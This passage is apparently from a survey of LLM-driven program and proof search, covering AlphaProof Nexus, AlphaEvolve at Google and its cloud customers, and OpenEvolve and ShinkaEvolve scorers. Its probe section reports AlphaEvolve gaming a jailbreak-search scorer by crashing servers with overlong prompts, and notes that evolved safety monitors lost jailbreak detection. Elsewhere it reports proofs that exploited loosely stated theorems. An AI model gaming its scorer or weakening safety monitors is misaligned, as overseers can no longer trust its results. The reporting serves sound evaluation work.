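One recorded session concerned Erdős problem 125, which is about the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers as one counts higher. The LLM guessed that they do not and wrote an outline. AlphaProof proved three supporting statements but failed on the central one. The LLM decided this step was too large and split it, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

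Lean therefore rejects unfinished sketches that fail its check, and the search ends when it accepts a complete proof. It does not rank unfinished sketches by how close they are to a proof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues addressed that problem with a model judge. A cheaper LLM, Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeatedly ranks seven sketches at a time. Its instructions give most weight to whether the strategy could work for the whole theorem, then to the quality of the gaps, then to logical correctness. A gap may cover a routine technical step, but one that hides the main idea is a serious flaw. The instructions also place a sketch with good gaps above one that has no gaps but follows a dead-end strategy.

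The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have. A sketch with estimated strength $\lambda$ gets the rating

$$\text{Elo}=1200+400\log_{10}\lambda.$$

A lead of 400 points means that the judge would prefer the stronger sketch about 91% of the time, and a lead of 40 points means about 56%. To choose what to work on next, the system takes the 64 highest-rated sketches, rescales their ratings to a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and computes

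$$q+0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{v+1},$$

where $v$ is the number of times it has already drawn that sketch and $V$ is the total number of draws among the 64. After 400 draws, the top sketch with $q=1$ and 39 draws scores 1.1. A weaker one with $q=0.3$ and only 3 draws scores 1.3 and goes ahead of it. The second term keeps the search from spending all its effort on one favourite.

In AlphaProof Nexus, a language model assigns the fitness score and Lean checks the proofs, which combines the top and bottom levels of Ding and colleagues' hierarchy of checks. A bad ranking wastes money, but Lean still rejects false proofs.

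Some evidence suggests that the rankings were imperfect. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of problems that the system failed to solve. Many put the whole difficulty into one gap that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite instructions not to. Others relied on nonexistent results that the LLM attributed to the mathematical literature. The judge may have missed these flaws, or every available sketch may have had them.

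The same failures show why a simple count of closed gaps would make a poor score. A sketch can have nine easy steps proved and an unproved tenth that just restates the original theorem. It would score 90% despite having made no progress towards a proof.

### Results, and whether the ratings mattered

The full system solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the other 344. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

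The success rate of nine out of 353, or 2.5%, is low, but it is more informative than a list of successes because it counts the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a similar test from later in 2026. Five AI models were given 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and Lean checked the final answers. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other models solved none. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Bloom chose the 68 problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest.

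After each solution to an Erdős problem, people checked that the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended. For two of the problems, the system found proofs that exploited a loose reading of the word "density". The team corrected the statements, and the system solved those too. An LLM had translated the integer-sequence conjectures into Lean, and the team required the system to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence before attempting each conjecture. A manual review afterwards confirmed that the 44 conjectures were correctly stated and previously unproved.

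If FunSearch's objection is right, a search without a graded score should do poorly on problems like these. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested something close to this with a basic agent that has no database, ratings or AlphaProof. Separate copies of the LLM each edit their own sketch repeatedly, reading Lean's error messages and leaving notes for their next session. This agent also solved all nine Erdős problems.

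The full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two of the six problems that the paper compares in detail, numbers 125 and 138, and cost about twice as much on the other four. On problem 138, giving the basic agent access to AlphaProof made no clear difference, so the full system's saving there probably came at least partly from the database and the ratings. The comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved by itself, or whether those would have included any that the full system missed.

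FunSearch's premise still holds, because Lean gives no numerical score for how close a failed proof came. But this has been less of a barrier than it seemed in 2023. Lean's error messages show where a proof breaks and what remains to be proved, and a strong LLM can use that information without a score. The strength of the model seems to matter a great deal. When the team ran the basic agent with smaller Gemini models, it solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof alone also solved none.

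Checking can also become a bottleneck. *h1* (2026) compares a later proof-writing system with AlphaProof Nexus on the same six problems. On problem 125, all of the later system's attempts ran into Lean's time limits.

### Quantum programs with proved costs

Some tasks require a proof and also have a natural quantity to improve, as in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026). LLM agents wrote quantum programs inside a Lean library, where each problem had a formal specification. They had to prove both that each program met its specification and what resources it needed to run.

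The proof of correctness is a pass/fail test. The agents tried to lower the algorithm's resource use, which therefore serves as a fitness score. Selection seems looser than in AlphaEvolve, though, and closer to the way a research group works than to a formula that draws parents from a database. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* that separate teams of agents worked on their own ideas and then shared results, partial progress and dead ends. Kohli adds that they discussed ideas at organized conferences.

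FunSearch's objection hardly applies here, because when two programs both have valid proofs, the more efficient one is better, just as a larger cap set is better than a smaller one. Lean plays a similar role to FunSearch's skeleton, but the agents have to supply the guarantee of validity themselves.

The researchers had to use proof to check the programs because the circuits are too large for an ordinary computer to simulate or for today's quantum processors to run. AlphaEvolve had earlier worked on circuits small enough to run. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had suggested circuits with ten times lower error than previous ones, which allowed the company's Willow processor to run complex molecular simulations.

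Kohli reports that the new programs improve on earlier ones by a factor of 290 for quantum arithmetic, 11 for a simulation relevant to fusion, 8 for photochemistry and 2.5 for drug metabolism. The factor of 290 is for computing the arcsine, which many quantum algorithms use to load numbers. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced the results for Google on 23 November in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. According to the announcement, as quoted in らぼまる's Japanese news summary *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), the fusion simulation improved by a factor of 11.8 on a measure that combines qubits and operations, and the number of error-corrected qubits fell from 5,650 to 4,338. If the measure multiplies the two, the number of operations fell about ninefold, so most of the improvement came from using fewer operations.

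These figures are calculated resource requirements, as 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report, also stresses. Nobody has yet run the program on a machine large enough to time it, so the "290x speedup" is not a measured one. It is more certain than a measured speedup in one respect, because Lean has checked the program's resource requirements as well as its correctness. People wrote the problem specifications, and a proof is only as useful as the specification it satisfies. Google has published the specifications with the Lean library and the solutions, so other researchers can check them.

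## AlphaEvolve in Google's infrastructure and at its cloud customers

AlphaEvolve's first results outside mathematics came from Google's computing infrastructure. The white paper by Novikov and colleagues describes four tasks, whose scorers differed a good deal by May 2025. The table separates what happened during each search from what happened afterward. TPUs are the AI chips that Google designs for itself.

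| Task | Gate during the search | Fitness score | Later check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduling | None needed | Simulator replaying past workloads | Recent workloads, then measurements in production | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| Matrix kernel for training Gemini | None needed | Running time on TPUs | Input shapes kept from the search | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% lower |
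| TPU arithmetic circuit | Not specified | Area and power use | Verification and review by chip designers | Unnecessary bits removed, no percentage given |
| Attention code | Same output as the original on random inputs | Running time on GPUs | Experts confirmed it for all inputs | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster |

### Cluster scheduling

A machine in a data centre strands resources when it runs out of memory while it still has processors free, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that Borg, Google's scheduler, uses to rank machines for a new job, starting from the rule then in production. Suppose the job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory. The winning rule gives that machine the priority

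$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule gives higher scores to machines whose free resources match the job's proportions. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its free processors and half of its free memory. It scores about −9 if the job would take 80% of its free processors and 10% of its free memory, which would leave a lot of memory and few processors to use it. Between two equally balanced machines, the emptier one scores higher, which is the opposite of the best-fit rule that FunSearch started from in its bin-packing experiment.

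The 0.7% saving is a production result, but the program was selected using a simulator. If the simulator had underrated a better program, the search would have dropped it before it ran on any real machine. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, but the white paper does not give the simulator's predicted saving, so it is hard to say how closely the two agreed.

Novikov and colleagues preferred the evolved rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug a few lines of code, although the score did not measure readability.

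### Two kernels and a circuit

A chip multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations before and after the multiplication. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing tile sizes in a kernel used to train Gemini, and scored each candidate rule by the kernel's measured running time on TPUs. Tile size changes how the chip organizes the work but not the mathematical operation, so the search did not need a correctness test. The team collected input shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search, and kept the other half to test whether the rule also worked on shapes not used in the search.

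The 23% is an average improvement over a rule written by experts. Novikov and colleagues don't give separate averages for the shapes used in the search and the shapes left out of it. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time is consistent with the 23% if the kernel took up about 5% of that time, since a 1.23-fold speedup of that share would save about 0.9% of the total. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said the search replaced weeks of expert effort, but the white paper puts it at several months. The difference suggests that nobody measured this saving as carefully as the running time.

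AlphaEvolve edited code in the hardware language Verilog for a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, removing some unnecessary bits to reduce the circuit's area and power use. Nobody can directly measure running time or power use on a chip that hasn't been built, and the white paper does not describe how the scorer estimated area and power use. The final proposal had to pass verification that the circuit still worked as before, and TPU designers validated the change.

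The tools that later turn Verilog into a detailed circuit found the same improvement on their own. A score based on the Verilog could therefore have counted a saving that the finished chip would have had anyway. Novikov and colleagues mention this, and value the result mainly as a demonstration that AlphaEvolve can improve a design early. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team, in a May 2026 review of the system's first year, quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit in the next generation of TPUs. It is not clear whether that is the same circuit.

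In the last of the four tasks, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated GPU code for attention, the core computation of LLMs. The compiler had already optimized this code heavily, and its format was awkward to edit because it was designed for debugging. A candidate's running time counted only if its output matched the original's on random inputs. Since random inputs can miss a rare failure, human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The speedups of 32% and 15% apply to one configuration of one heavily used model, and the white paper reports no deployment.

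In 2025, two of Google's four infrastructure tasks already used measured running time as a fitness score. This differed from FunSearch and came with a new kind of task: making existing code faster.

### Compilers

A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. One of its decisions is whether to inline a function, which means copying the function's code into the place that calls it. Inlining can make a program faster, and it can make it larger or smaller. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write new inlining rules for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler.

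LLVM checks that an inlining decision is legal before it consults the rule, so a bad rule can make the compiled program slow or large but can't make it incorrect. The candidate still has to work as part of the compiler. When the LLM wrote complete rules, including the numerical constants, more than 65% of samples were invalid. When the LLM wrote only a template and a separate tuning program chose the constants, the share fell to 13%, because the tuner could try many constants on a template that already compiled.

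Chen and colleagues scored a rule for size by compiling one of Google's internal search applications and measuring the finished file. Google had earlier trained a neural network for the same decision using a proxy, the size of the code in randomly sampled parts of a program. The strongest kind of evidence for a shift in scoring is a change of scorer on the same task, and this case comes close. However, the earlier system was not an LLM search, and both scores measure the size of compiled code, though the newer one covers the whole program.

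After a day and a half, the search had found a rule that made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. In later checks on different code, the new rule saved between 5.75% and 5.95% on four monthly snapshots of the application. It saved an average of 8.79% on more than ten other production programs, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. The gain on held-out programs can exceed the gain during the search if LLVM's standard rule happens to do worse on those programs.

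The one-year review credits AlphaEvolve with insights for compiler optimization that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. This is probably the 8.79% from *Magellan*, since several of that paper's authors appear in the review's acknowledgments. If so, the reduction was measured on other programs after the search, which had scored candidates by the size of a single application.

Running time proved much harder to improve than size. Chen and colleagues warn that small benchmarks are often poor proxies for large production programs, so they timed clang, LLVM's own compiler for C and C++, after building it with each candidate rule. The results were noisy and expensive to obtain:

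- With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search levelled off at 2.4% slower than the standard rule after 60 rounds.
- With Gemini 3 Pro, it still had not beaten the standard rule after 100 rounds, which took about a week.
- When Gemini 3 Pro started from the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, it finally produced one that was 0.61% faster.

Because running time varies from one run to the next and file size does not, a 0.61% speedup is harder to establish than a 5% reduction in file size, even though users may care more about speed.

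Two of the paper's other experiments used calculated scores. One search chose among equivalent versions of a computation by adding up estimated costs, and improved on hand-written rules by 7%. Another divided neural networks among TPUs, using a public contest's scoring function. It trained on the contest's five public cases and held out the 20 private ones for testing. Chen and colleagues also allow for faster proxies, such as a static cost model, when compiling and running everything would take too long.

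### Encryption on TPUs

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it needs roughly 100 to 100,000 times as much computing and memory. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, tried to reduce this cost. A mistake here could do more than give a wrong answer, because it could also weaken the encryption, so a candidate faced several gates:

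1. It had to compile and pass tests on random inputs, including tests of its separate parts.
2. It had to encrypt random data, compute with it, decrypt the result and get the expected answer.
3. If it changed the encryption scheme's parameters, a standard estimator had to rate the scheme at 128 bits of security or more.

The fitness score for candidates that passed was their negative running time on a TPU, so faster code scored higher. With 100 TPUs and 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the time for bootstrapping, a central and compute-intensive operation in one of the two schemes, from 10 to 4 milliseconds. In the other scheme, it made two operations 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

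Gorantala and colleagues had to revise both the correctness test and the score. An early test did not cover every value of a lookup table with three inputs, so a fast but incorrect program could pass. They changed the test to check the whole table, which takes little computation because a table with three binary inputs has only eight entries. Nobody could test a whole encryption scheme exhaustively.

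The team first optimized a single operation, the multiplication of polynomials, but a faster multiplication did not make the complete computation faster. When they evolved a larger piece of the code and scored it by the time for the whole bootstrapping step, that time fell from 10 to 5.6 milliseconds. Both scores were running times on real hardware, so even an accurate measurement can be a poor proxy for the quantity that matters.

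The biggest single gain came from deleting a conversion between number formats. This was safe because the values were always between 0 and 255, and the existing format can hold those exactly. A programmer reviews the best code before merging it into the library, because automatically checking that the old and new code are equivalent is still an unsolved problem for programs like these.

### Results without a named scorer

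Google has published the outcome but not the scoring function for some of its best-known AlphaEvolve results from 2026. One of these involves Spanner, Google's distributed database, which periodically merges and rewrites its stored files and so writes more data to storage than its users asked it to. The ratio of the two amounts is called write amplification. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for these merges and reduced write amplification by 20%, which would, for example, lower it from 10 gigabytes written per gigabyte of user data to 8.

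The one-year review does not identify the scorer, which could have been a simulator, a test database replaying recorded traffic, or a Spanner service in use. It also does not state where the 20% was measured. The wording suggests that the real system improved, but as the scheduling rule shows, such an improvement reveals little about how the search scored candidates.

The review reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules that decide what a computer removes from fast memory when it needs space. People had needed months, but the review gives neither the score nor the size of the improvement. It also reports a 5% gain in the accuracy of predicting natural disasters across 20 categories, but doesn't describe the test data. Such results are not evidence that deployment metrics were used in scoring.

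### What cloud customers scored

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects accounts from more than a dozen organizations that had early access. Customers write the scorer and run it on their own machines. Google's service sends them candidate programs and receives only the scores, so customers can keep their data private.

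The scorer has to be deterministic, according to the announcement. This requirement works well for recorded data and simulators but poorly for live metrics, because the same program can score higher on a busy Monday than on a quiet Sunday. When the product was in private preview, Google Cloud called the customer's scorer a "ground truth" evaluator, though its accuracy depends on how well the customer builds it. The examples in *Use AlphaEvolve*, part of Google Cloud's documentation, include a machine-learning pipeline that a remote scorer evaluates and a guide to combining several goals with weights.

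These accounts come from a vendor and its customers, and companies whose trials failed are unlikely to appear. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that the announcement includes no independent benchmarks. The accounts are still useful for learning what people chose to score.

Coolblue, an online retailer, gave one of the clearest descriptions. It used AlphaEvolve to improve its forecasts of demand over 28 days. The usual measure of error in such forecasts, WMAPE, is the sum of all the misses divided by total sales:

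$$\text{WMAPE}=\frac{\sum_i |\text{actual}_i-\text{forecast}_i|}{\sum_i \text{actual}_i}.$$

If a shop sells 100 washing machines, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%, but the lower one may leave the shop without stock. Coolblue's score therefore included a strict penalty for forecasting too little, along with accuracy over the first seven days and over the full 28. After about 200 iterations, WMAPE was more than 5% lower than with the forecast in production. This benchmark score was computed on stored data and designed to reflect a business cost, but it did not directly measure empty shelves or unsold stock.

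FM Logistic, which runs warehouses, evolved the rules that group orders into picking tours at a site in Poland with more than 17,700 storage locations. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a scorer that used 60 tours, covering just over an hour of work, and rewarded programs for a short average distance per item picked. Programs lost points for overloading a forklift, leaving out an order, assigning a box twice, letting newer orders overtake older ones, or taking too long to compute a plan. The penalty for leaving out orders addresses the kind of scoring flaw that let a program in the transaction-scheduling benchmark win by skipping almost all its work.

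Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’* adds that FM Logistic tested each change in a simulation of the warehouse, so the scorer was a simulator running on recorded orders. A penalty is weaker than a gate, which rejects any program that breaks a rule, because a penalized program can still score best if it saves enough distance. FM Logistic has not published the size of its penalties, which determines whether this could happen.

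The new rules are now in use, and tours are 10.4% shorter. The reported saving of 15,000 km a year is almost certainly at least partly a projection, because FM Logistic dates the change to early 2026 and Klimowicz and Nawalgaria published the figure that March. A 10.4% reduction that saves 15,000 km implies that workers had been travelling about 144,000 km a year.

Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest machine-learning models and also reports better model quality. Speed is measured on hardware, and quality is normally measured on stored test data. The company also had to meet strict reproducibility requirements, which according to InfoQ meant that results had to match bit for bit. That requirement would work well as a pass/fail check, but the announcement doesn't describe how the scorer combined speed, quality and reproducibility.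 AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. Unless Klarna ran many tests in parallel, it probably scored short training runs rather than complete ones.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve on kernels for its Frontier supercomputer. The system compiled and ran each candidate on Frontier's AMD graphics processors and checked it against rules for numerical accuracy. This is the clearest case among the customers of running candidates on the target machine. The laboratory doesn't name the fitness score, which was presumably running time. It also doesn't report a speedup figure, and it calls the work an encouraging first step.

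Other customers reveal less about their scorers. *AlphaEvolve Pod*, a technical account by the advertising company WPP, mentions a "user-defined metric" for models that predict how well a campaign will do. The table gives the most likely reading of several accounts.

| Customer | What evolved | Likely basis of the score | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinaxis | Forecasting and optimization algorithms | Accuracy and running time on benchmark data | Over 22% on key accuracy metrics, over 90% less running time |
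| WPP | Models of campaign performance | Predictions checked against past campaigns | Up to 10% in accuracy |
| Pebble | A formula for how fast GPUs serve an AI model | Error of the predicted speed | 56% less error |
| JetBrains | Code in its programming tools | Speed on a benchmark that engineers control | 15–20% |
| Old Dominion University | Programs that model death rates by age | A composite fitness score | 19% higher score |

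Several of these results did not come from a service in use, though they could be read that way. Pebble's candidates were formulas that predict how fast GPUs serve AI models, so the improvement is in the accuracy of the predictions. Kinaxis described its gains as coming from early testing on benchmark datasets, a qualification that InfoQ's summary omits. Old Dominion University is unusual in reporting the fitness score itself.

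Customers used business data in the scorer, often with penalties that reflect how their operations work. They then deployed the winner, as Google had done with its scheduling rule. None of these accounts describes a search that tested candidates on real shoppers, warehouse workers or advertising audiences and chose among them by the results.

### Probes that monitor Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a scorer failed during development, which company announcements seldom do. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Using probes costs far less than having another LLM read every request, and Google now uses them in public versions of Gemini.

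AlphaEvolve started from a standard design, called an attention probe, and tried about 2,500 alternatives. The scorer trained each one, tested it on validation data and multiplied each of its error rates by a weight, such as 200 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 4 for missed attacks. The fitness score depended on the largest of these products. If a probe raised false alarms on 0.5% of ordinary requests and missed 20% of attacks, the products would be 1.0 and 0.8. Catching more attacks would then not improve the score until the false alarm rate fell.

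The score covered only some kinds of error. It included errors on long prompts with an attack hidden in them, but not errors on jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get around a model's defences. The team later retrained two of the evolved designs, one from early in the run and one from the end, and compared them with the starting design on a wider set of tests.

| | Starting probe | Early evolved probe | Final evolved probe |
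|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts (in the score) | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Missed jailbreaks (not in the score) | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Overall weighted test error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |

The evolved probes were much better at what the search had rewarded, but worse at detecting jailbreaks. They were still an improvement overall, and the final one did about as well as the researchers' own best designs. But the overall error fell by only 28%, whereas the errors tracked during the run had suggested that AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap to a perfect probe. The two figures use different weights and test data, so they are not strictly comparable. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the evolved probes improved less on the final tests than the run had led them to expect.

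The team attributes part of the difference to noise. The same design gives a somewhat better or worse probe depending on the random numbers used to start its training, so a search that keeps the best scores favors designs that scored well by chance. If all 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best would still appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Training each design four times and averaging the results would halve this apparent advantage but take four times as much computing. The team added repeated training to the scorer and experimented with simulating a simplified search to find out how much computing time was worth spending on the repeats.

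In a separate search for prompts that would get past Gemini's defences, AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in the scorer. It sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the scorer counted the missing response as a successful attack. The team changed the scorer to count a missing response as a failure, and they report that such surprises were common.

Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, comparing the fitness score with metrics that the search does not optimize, and finding out why those metrics lag behind the score before starting a larger run. This catches many flaws early. The held-out metrics still influence the next version of the scorer, even though they never enter a fitness score. A team that repeats this cycle many times will gradually fit its scorer to those metrics too, and will need fresh test data to learn how good the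 final program is.

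## OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and other open-source systems

AlphaEvolve is a closed system, and many of Google's cloud customers describe their scorers only briefly. Open-source systems are easier to inspect. Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve in May 2025, the same month Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. Sakana AI, which had already built a system for writing GPU kernels, released ShinkaEvolve in September. In both frameworks, the user writes the scorer, which can be an exact checker, a simulator, a hardware measurement or something else. The framework's rules determine how the scores are used, and a careless scorer can interact badly with those rules.

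### Inside an OpenEvolve evaluator

An OpenEvolve evaluator works like AlphaEvolve's `evaluate` function and receives the location of a candidate program as its input. For circle packing, a minimal evaluator based on the template in OpenEvolve's guide to its examples could look like this:

```python
def evaluate(program_path):
    try:
        centers, radii = run_program(program_path)
        if not is_valid(centers, radii):
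            return {"combined_score": 0.0}
        return {"combined_score": sum(radii)}
    except Exception as e:
        return {"combined_score": 0.0, "error": str(e)}
```

`combined_score` is the fitness score, and higher is better. The validity test keeps invalid packings below valid ones only because every valid packing scores above zero. On a task where working programs have negative scores, such as a minimization task that scores a result of 3.2 as −3.2, the same template would rank a crash, which scores zero, above every working program.

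According to OpenEvolve's developer guide, evaluators should always return `combined_score`, and the system averages the other numbers if it is missing. If an evaluator returns only an accuracy of 0.9 and a running time of 12 seconds, the average is 6.45. A program with the same accuracy that takes 20 seconds would get 10.45, so the search would favor slower programs.

The average used as the fitness score leaves out any numbers that the user has chosen as features. OpenEvolve uses these features in a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the population varied. The method sorts programs into a grid by, for example, code length and memory use, and keeps the highest-scoring program in each cell. A short program that scores 0.6 can therefore survive alongside a long one that scores 0.8.

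Like AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve can test candidates in stages, normally three:

1. A quick check covers syntax and basic correctness.
2. A small test measures performance.
3. The full evaluation runs.

Each stage has a threshold score. This saves time, but a threshold on a small test can also remove good programs. FunSearch's bin-packing rule had a much smaller advantage on short lists than on long ones, so a search that first required a large gain on short lists would have rejected it.

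An evaluator can also return text, which OpenEvolve calls artifacts. These include error messages, compiler warnings and profiling data (measurements of where a program spends its time). In the example in OpenEvolve's main documentation, a warning about an inefficient memory access pattern appears in the prompt for the next program. By default, the prompt can include up to 20 kilobytes of artifacts. Artifacts don't change a program's score, but they show the LLM why a program failed.

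Dria's *towards open evolutionary agents* tested OpenEvolve with and without error feedback on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which systems write faster versions of numerical functions. The average speedup was 1.29 with the feedback and 1.07 without it. This is one company's experiment, but it is consistent with the results from AlphaProof Nexus, where a basic agent made good use of Lean's error messages without any graded score.

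OpenEvolve can also use an LLM to review the code. This review is off by default and has a default weight of 0.1 in the final score when a user turns it on.

### What the published examples measure

OpenEvolve comes with more than a dozen examples. Four of them cover quite different kinds of scorer.

| Example | Basis of the score | Kind of scorer | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Sum of the radii | Numerical checker with a small tolerance | 2.634 |
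| Attention kernel for Apple GPUs | Running time on an Apple chip | Hardware measurement | 2.8 times as fast on an M1 Pro |
| Sorting in Rust | Benchmark of the compiled program | Hardware measurement | Sorting that adapts to the data |
| Signal filter | Weighted errors on five generated signals | Simulator score | Score up 23% |

In OpenEvolve's *Rust Adaptive Sorting Evolution*, a Python evaluator compiles each candidate and benchmarks those that compile. For the Apple kernel, the sample prompt in the documentation includes an instruction not to change the algorithm's correctness, but an LLM can fail to follow this, and only a test of the output can enforce correctness. The prompt also sets a goal of 5–15% better performance, far below the 2.8-fold speedup the project advertises.

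The filter example shows how little a percentage gain can reveal about a composite score. The task is to remove noise from a signal without delaying it or smoothing away real changes. OpenEvolve's *Real-Time Adaptive Signal Processing Algorithm Evolution* combines four penalties:

$$J=0.3\,S+0.2\,L_{\text{recent}}+0.2\,L_{\text{avg}}+0.3\,R.$$

$S$ counts changes of direction in the filtered signal, and $R$ counts those that don't match the clean signal. The two $L$ terms measure how far the output is from the input, at the latest sample and on average. The evaluator can count false changes of direction because it generated the clean signals itself. It couldn't count them in a recording from a real sensor.

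After 130 iterations, the search had replaced a moving average with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. The score, where higher is better, rose from about 0.30 to 0.3712, and processing time fell from 20 to 11 milliseconds. The correlation between the filtered and clean signals improved by 22%, but only to 0.147, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the clean signal. OpenEvolve describes the result as expert-level, which seems hard to justify on these figures.

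### Circle packing and its last digits

Open-source systems have used a circle-packing problem from the AlphaEvolve white paper as a demonstration more than any other problem. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Scoring is fast and needs no special hardware, and new systems can try to beat AlphaEvolve's result of 2.63586.

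The project's announcement, OpenEvolve (2025), describes a search that started from circles arranged in rings, with radii that summed to about 1.87. The sum reached 2.18 by generation 10 and about 2.32, with a grid, by generation 100. The developer then began a second phase with a new prompt that suggested optimization techniques. The LLM wrote a program that passed the problem to SLSQP, a standard optimizer in Python's SciPy library, and the sum rose to 2.634. Because the scorer was the same in both phases, much of the later gain probably came from the prompt's suggestion.

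The programmer alfredclwong (2025) saw this manual prompting as a weakness and built another version that beat OpenEvolve's result. OpenEvolve's checker allowed an error of $10^{-6}$ in packings, while alfredclwong's allowed only $10^{-9}$.

Computers round numbers, so a checker with no tolerance may reject circles that only touch. But a tolerance lets circles be slightly too big. Two equal circles with centers 0.5 apart overlap if their radii exceed 0.25, but a checker that accepts an overlap of $10^{-6}$ allows radii up to 0.2500005.

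If the checker allows an error of $10^{-6}$ in each distance between circles and in each distance to a wall, shrinking every radius by $10^{-6}$ makes any accepted packing valid. With 26 circles, this lowers the sum of the radii by $26\times10^{-6}$, or 0.000026, so the tolerance can add at most that much to the best possible score.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) made a similar repair to their own record in *ShinkaEvolve*. They had used OpenEvolve's checker, and shrinking each radius by $10^{-8}$ was enough to satisfy AlphaEvolve's exact checker. They also ran a separate search with the exact checker from the start.

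| Packing | Sum of radii | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | Exact |
| ShinkaEvolve, about 150 evaluations | 2.635983099 | Tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
| The same packing, slightly shrunk | 2.635982839 | Exact |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate exact search | 2.635977709 | Exact |

ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is about 0.00012, more than four times what the tolerance could add, so the improvement is real. The differences between later records are much smaller. In an entry for a human-competitive results award, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026) report a score of 2.63598325, which is 0.00000015 above the first ShinkaEvolve figure. The tolerance could add more than 170 times that much. Scores this close can be ranked reliably only if every packing has passed the same checker.

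Lange and colleagues also report that the search with the exact checker needed more than the 150 evaluations used in the original run, which allowed a tolerance. They recommend searching with a relaxed scorer and repairing the best result afterward. This works well for circles, where the repair is very easy, but a program that depends on a flaw in its scorer may be harder to repair.

The count of 150 evaluations also excludes some of ShinkaEvolve's computation. The winning program itself ran many optimization steps, combining SLSQP with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts worse solutions to escape a local optimum. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs nearly identical to earlier ones before scoring them, so the LLMs may have written more than 150 programs.

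### ShinkaEvolve's choice of parents

ShinkaEvolve uses scores more gently than FunSearch. In its main method for choosing parents, a program with fitness $F_i$ and $N_i$ offspring has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i-m)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+N_i},$$

where $m$ is the median fitness and $\lambda$ was 10 for circle packing. A program at the median gets 0.5 for the first factor, and one whose radii sum to 0.03 more gets about 0.57. The second factor falls from 1 to 0.5 as soon as a program has had one offspring. Late in the search, when the scores are close together, the number of offspring therefore matters more than the score. In FunSearch's cap set search, one extra vector made a group about 22,000 times as likely to supply a parent.

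The formula keeps the search from settling on one program too early. In Lange and colleagues' tests on circle packing, always choosing the best program improved results quickly at first but then stalled, while the weighted method kept improving. ShinkaEvolve also shows the LLM some of the highest-scoring programs as examples.

### Agents, contests and model training

The other three tasks in the ShinkaEvolve paper have noisier or more expensive scorers than circle packing. Each also has a later check.

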